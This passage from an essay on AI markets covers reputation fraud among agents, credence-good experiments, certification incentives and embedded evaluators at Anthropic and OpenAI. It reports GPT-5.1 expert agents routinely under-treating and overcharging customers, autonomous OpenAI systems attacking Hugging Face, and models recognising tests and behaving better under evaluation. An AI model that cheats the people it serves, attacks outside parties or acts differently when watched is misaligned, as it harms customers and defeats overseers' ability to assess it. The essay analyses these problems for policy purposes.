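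Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probable false identities if their accounts traced back to the same original source of money. They flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 16 per cent of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87 per cent on Base would have no rating. The method probably flags some genuine reviewers, since strangers can get their first funds from the same place. However, the lack of evidence behind the ratings doesn't depend on this method.

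The standard's designers had warned that simple averages were open to this abuse and expected others to build filters, but none had emerged yet. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the damage instead. Agents set limits on how much trust they extend to one another, and these limits cap what a buyer can lose. However many identities a deceiver creates, together they can't draw on more trust than honest agents have already extended to its part of the network.

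These findings show that a reputation system for agents can fail, but not that good agents have left the market because of it. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on the ratings. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in the payments the researchers could trace, so little money was at stake.

### When agents hire experts

Reputation works best when bad results eventually become visible, but with credence goods they often stay hidden. Erlei and Meub (2026) studied these goods in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, play both the experts and the customers in a standard laboratory game.

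Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big one costs 6 and fixes both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, who can also stay away and keep 1.6. An expert can cheat by giving a small treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving a big treatment for a small problem, or charging for a big treatment after giving a small one.

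In single-round games with no rules against cheating, the market collapsed. GPT-5.1 experts with no particular goal charged an average of 5 for a small treatment and 8 for a big one, and always planned to give the small one and charge for the big one. Customers could expect a 50% chance of a cure, with an expected value of 5, for a price of 8, and none took part. When the rules made experts liable for solving the problem, every customer took part.

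Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most customers entered the market, but experts kept cheating. Erlei and Meub compared the results with a 2011 experiment in which people played the same game. The table shows how often experts under-treated big problems and how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieved. "Verifiable" means that customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert can't overcharge. They still can't see which treatment they needed.

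| Players | Under-treatment, hidden | Under-treatment, verifiable | Gain achieved, hidden | Gain achieved, verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no reputation | 73% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| People, reputation | 64% | 36% | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, no reputation | 100% | 100% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, reputation | 87% | 99% | 78% | 50% |
| Selfish GPT-5.1, no reputation | 100% | 97% | 50% | 20% |
| Selfish GPT-5.1, reputation | 100% | 100% | 19% | 35% |

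Verifiability helped people in both cases. To use it well, a customer has to compare the expert's profit on each treatment. If an expert charges 3 for a small treatment and 7 for a big one, it earns 1 on either and has no reason to cheat. If it charges 3 and 5, it earns 1 on the small treatment and loses 1 on the big one, so it will always give the small one. The second expert charges less but cures only half its customers. GPT-5.1 customers mostly chose experts by price. They paid 2.7 to 2.9 on average in the verifiable markets, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for people, and their experts kept cheating.

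The fall from 47 to 9 per cent probably exaggerates the harm from verifiability. When experts give only small treatments, they cure only the customers with small problems. The profits Erlei and Meub report imply that these customers made up about 63 per cent of the market without verifiability and 40 per cent of the market with it, although the share should have been about half in both. With equal shares, the market would have achieved about 25 per cent of the possible gain without verifiability and 31 per cent with it. The evidence is therefore much stronger that verifiability failed to stop the cheating than that it did damage.

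The experts' instructions made far more difference. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care only about fairness, or only about the combined payoff, under-treatment stayed below 13 per cent and the markets achieved 75 to 95 per cent of the possible gain. But experts told to care about the combined payoff charged so little that they lost money in the hidden markets. Customers also can't normally see the instructions given to a stranger's agent. The results come from one model, and newer models may respond more to experts' incentives.

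### Who gets the work

Trade was also more concentrated among the agents than among people. An expert with at least one customer served about three of the four on average, compared with one and a half in the human experiment.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labour market where skill is hidden and reputation is public. They found that the AI agents with the best reputations can take much of the work, because each agent can do many jobs at once. Work was most concentrated when all jobs needed the same skill, and less concentrated when they needed many different ones. Akerlof warned that institutions that vouch for quality can concentrate power, and agents' ability to take on many jobs could make this worse.

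Chiu and colleagues also found that language-model agents spent more time improving their skills when pay depended on the quality of the work than when they received a flat fee. Publishing the winning bids led agents to undercut each other and train less.

People may not be able to judge even the agents that work for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real goods for the company's employees. In the December 2025 experiment, 69 employees each had a budget of $100, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Stronger models negotiated better prices, but the people with weaker ones did not notice they were getting worse deals.

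## What disclosure and outside evaluation can repair

Owners of good cars in Akerlof's model want to prove that their cars are good but can't. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out, in separate papers, what happens when sellers can prove their quality. They assumed that a seller may stay silent but cannot lie. The best seller reveals its quality first. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best reveals its quality too, and so on. Where this process, called disclosure unravelling, works, it reverses the damage done by adverse selection.

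### Proof and silence

Suppose five AI models are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a customer. If all five developers stay silent, customers pay the average, 60. The developer of the best model can get 100 by publishing proof, so it does. The other four are worth 50 on average, so the developer of the model worth 80 has a reason to publish too.

| Models still silent | Price of a silent model | Best silent developer's income from free proof | Its income if proof costs 15 |
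|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 | 85 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

When proof is free, publishing is profitable in every row until only the worst model is left, and customers can then infer its value too. When proof costs 15, disclosure stops at the fourth row, because the developer of the model worth 40 would earn 25 by publishing but earns 30 by staying silent along with the developer of the worst model.

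Whether a developer publishes depends partly on what customers infer from silence. If they assume that only the developer of the worst model would stay silent, they pay 20 for a model without published proof. The developer of the model worth 40 then does better by publishing, which leaves it 25 after the cost of proof. Silence and disclosure are both stable outcomes at this cost.

Long (2023), in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, makes a similar calculation for a market where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a certificate costs 0.1, the lowest-quality fifth of sellers go without one. If it costs more than 0.5, nobody buys it.

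So unravelling requires a measure that customers can check at low cost. Customers must also understand the measure, distrust any developer that won't publish its result, and believe that the developer knows the result. A developer may be silent because it never ran the test, or because no settled test exists, as with the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Safety meets few of these conditions, while response times meet all of them, since any customer can time a model.

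### Customers who can't read the certificate

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, study what happens when proof is truthful but only some customers understand it. In their theory, two firms compete, and each offers either a basic AI model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to make. A firm that offers the reliable model can pay for certification. Customers who understand the certificate will pay for reliability. The rest choose mainly on price and speed, although they too would benefit from fewer errors.

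Invented numbers, put into the paper's equations, show how the market goes wrong. Each is an average per customer in the market. Reliability is worth 30, the slower response lowers the model's value to the customer by 2, and the reliable model costs 4 more to run. If 40 per cent of customers understand the certificate, the average customer will pay only 12 for reliability. Habit and existing software also tie customers to one firm or the other, with the strength of that tie set at 10.

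When both firms sell basic models, each earns 5. If one upgrades to a reliable model, it wins 60 per cent of the customers and earns 7.2, so it will spend at most 2.2 on development. The upgrade is worth 14.3 to customers and firms together. If development costs 5, neither firm upgrades, although one upgrade would leave customers and firms 9.3 better off in total.

The paper calls this a quality trap. It is closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection, because the firms never build the better product.

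Clearer certificates help only by raising the share of customers who understand them. In the example, that share has to rise from 40 to about 61 per cent before a firm upgrades. Liability doesn't depend on customers' understanding. If the maker of a basic model had to pay damages of 7 per customer for errors, one firm would upgrade even though most customers still couldn't understand a certificate.

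A minimum standard bans the basic model, which produces a gain of 14 in the example, more than a single upgrade does. But if reliability is worth only 12 to each customer, as it might be to people drafting casual emails, the ban causes a loss of 4. The paper therefore favours standards for particular uses, such as medicine or legal work, over one rule for every model. It also suggests reducing liability for firms that pass an audit.

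None of this includes data on how many customers can understand an AI safety report. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment used accuracy scores well, but an accuracy score is a single number, which is probably easier to understand than a report.

### Hygiene grades and trust seals

In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants with a card showing an A, B or C from their hygiene inspection, for display at the entrance. Customers could read this certification at a glance. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

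Later research undermined that last result, the one people usually quote. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same fall in illness in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit the region before the grade cards were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. The evidence that grades changed the behaviour of restaurants and diners is stronger than the evidence that they made anyone healthier.

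Website trust seals did worse. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites carrying the privacy seal of TRUSTe, a certification company, with sites that lacked it. Using ratings from a service that tested for spam and harmful downloads, he found that about 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the uncertified ones. The seal was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from it. A seal separates good sellers from bad only if bad sellers find it too difficult or expensive to obtain, which is the condition Mittal sets for AI agents.

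### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified. A certifier paid this way earns more by attracting more sellers, so it has little incentive to be strict.

Long shows that a certifier can earn more by making its reports less accurate, even when customers know exactly what it is doing. If it always reports the truth, it earns most by charging 0.25. The better half of sellers buy a certificate, so the certifier earns 0.125 per seller in the market. If it instead reports the true quality half the time and a random number the other half, weak sellers have a chance of a flattering result. Going without a certificate would also mark them as the worst, so all but the very worst buy one. The certifier can then charge 0.375 and earn three times as much.

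The best-known AI evaluators avoid taking fees from the companies they examine. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside the company. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies for funding, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is assessing OpenAI, takes no payment either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

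An evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself. METR's access also depends on Anthropic's consent, which Anthropic can withdraw. That seems the more serious problem, because an evaluator with no social ties to the industry would still need the company's permission.

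### What is in force in December 2026

| Arrangement | Status | What becomes checkable | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether a developer keeps to its published safety framework | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but backed by the AI Act | How a developer assessed and reduced serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office |
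| METR at Anthropic | Announced in October 2026 | Whether Anthropic's claims about risk fit its internal evidence | METR |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Pilots announced in November 2026 | Selected claims about model behaviour and monitoring | Four outside organisations |
| US testing before release | Voluntary | What a model can do before the public gets it | The federal government |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion in September 2026 | Results of tests before release | The proposed body |

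SB 53 makes some voluntary promises legally binding. Developers of the most advanced models must, if their revenue is above $500 million, publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes false statements about these risks, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This should make it easier to find out whether companies have kept their commitments, which Stelling found difficult. But developers write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, so a customer can't tell which of two models is safer by comparing their developers' frameworks.

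European regulators learn more about AI models than customers do. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send detailed reports on their most capable models to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The American federal testing framework is even less open. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose details of it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Confidential government testing might prevent a disaster, but it can't help a careful developer win more customers.

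A standards body could let buyers compare models if it gave every model the same tests and published the results. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. An industry-run body would again raise the question of who pays the certifier.

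### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the limits of this approach. A model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, before release, and much of the risk depends on the developer's own monitoring and procedures. Some models also recognise when they are being tested.

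In September 2026, after autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of several developers endorsed placing evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team.

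METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

This access has already shown how much a published report can leave out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central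 estimate, but a reader could not have known how close that estimate was to two.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a judgment no customer or journalist could have reached from outside.

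Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. For now METR's assessment is also something of a credence good, since the public has to rely on METR's reputation.

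METR has also examined several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But the report covered the agents these companies use in their own work, which differ from the products customers buy.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

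- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are.
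- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's work looks least like certification, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

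OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce are unusually explicit. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

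Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot does not amount to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

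The most useful term may be the modest right to disclose the limits of an evaluation. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Disclosure unravelling works only if people notice that a company is withholding information, and these rights let them see that. They may still not know why, because a company might black out a paragraph to protect a trade secret or to hide bad news.

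### The case against

Small companies find it harder to afford proof. A $1 million evaluation costs 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $10 million. A careful small developer may therefore stay silent, and customers who distrust silence will assume it is careless. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, but customers then can't tell from a company's silence whether it is careful. Expensive certification could also strengthen the largest developers, which is the concentration of power that Akerlof warned about.

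Trade secrets can justify limits on disclosure, but companies can also use them to withhold more than they need to. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, notes that revealing the information needed to show that an AI system is safe may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He adds that inspectors visit chemical factories and nuclear weapons sites under rules that protect secrets. Byrne similarly told Anthropic that a good reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee.

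A developer can also train a model to pass a particular test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. An AI model that learns to tell tests from real use could behave better in tests even if its developer did not intend this. Access to training records helps because an evaluator can look at how the model learned to pass.

Some researchers want to replace trust in evaluators with cryptographic or statistical proofs of particular claims. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that these methods reduce complicated questions to ones a computer can check, which leaves loopholes for dishonest developers and encourages misplaced trust. The identity check for resold models could mislead customers in this way if they took a pass as evidence of safety.

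Even an accurate finding doesn't oblige a developer to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults they find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI backs, would require leading developers to have embedded evaluators. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has had its clearest effect so far in politics. NPR reports that it prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors.
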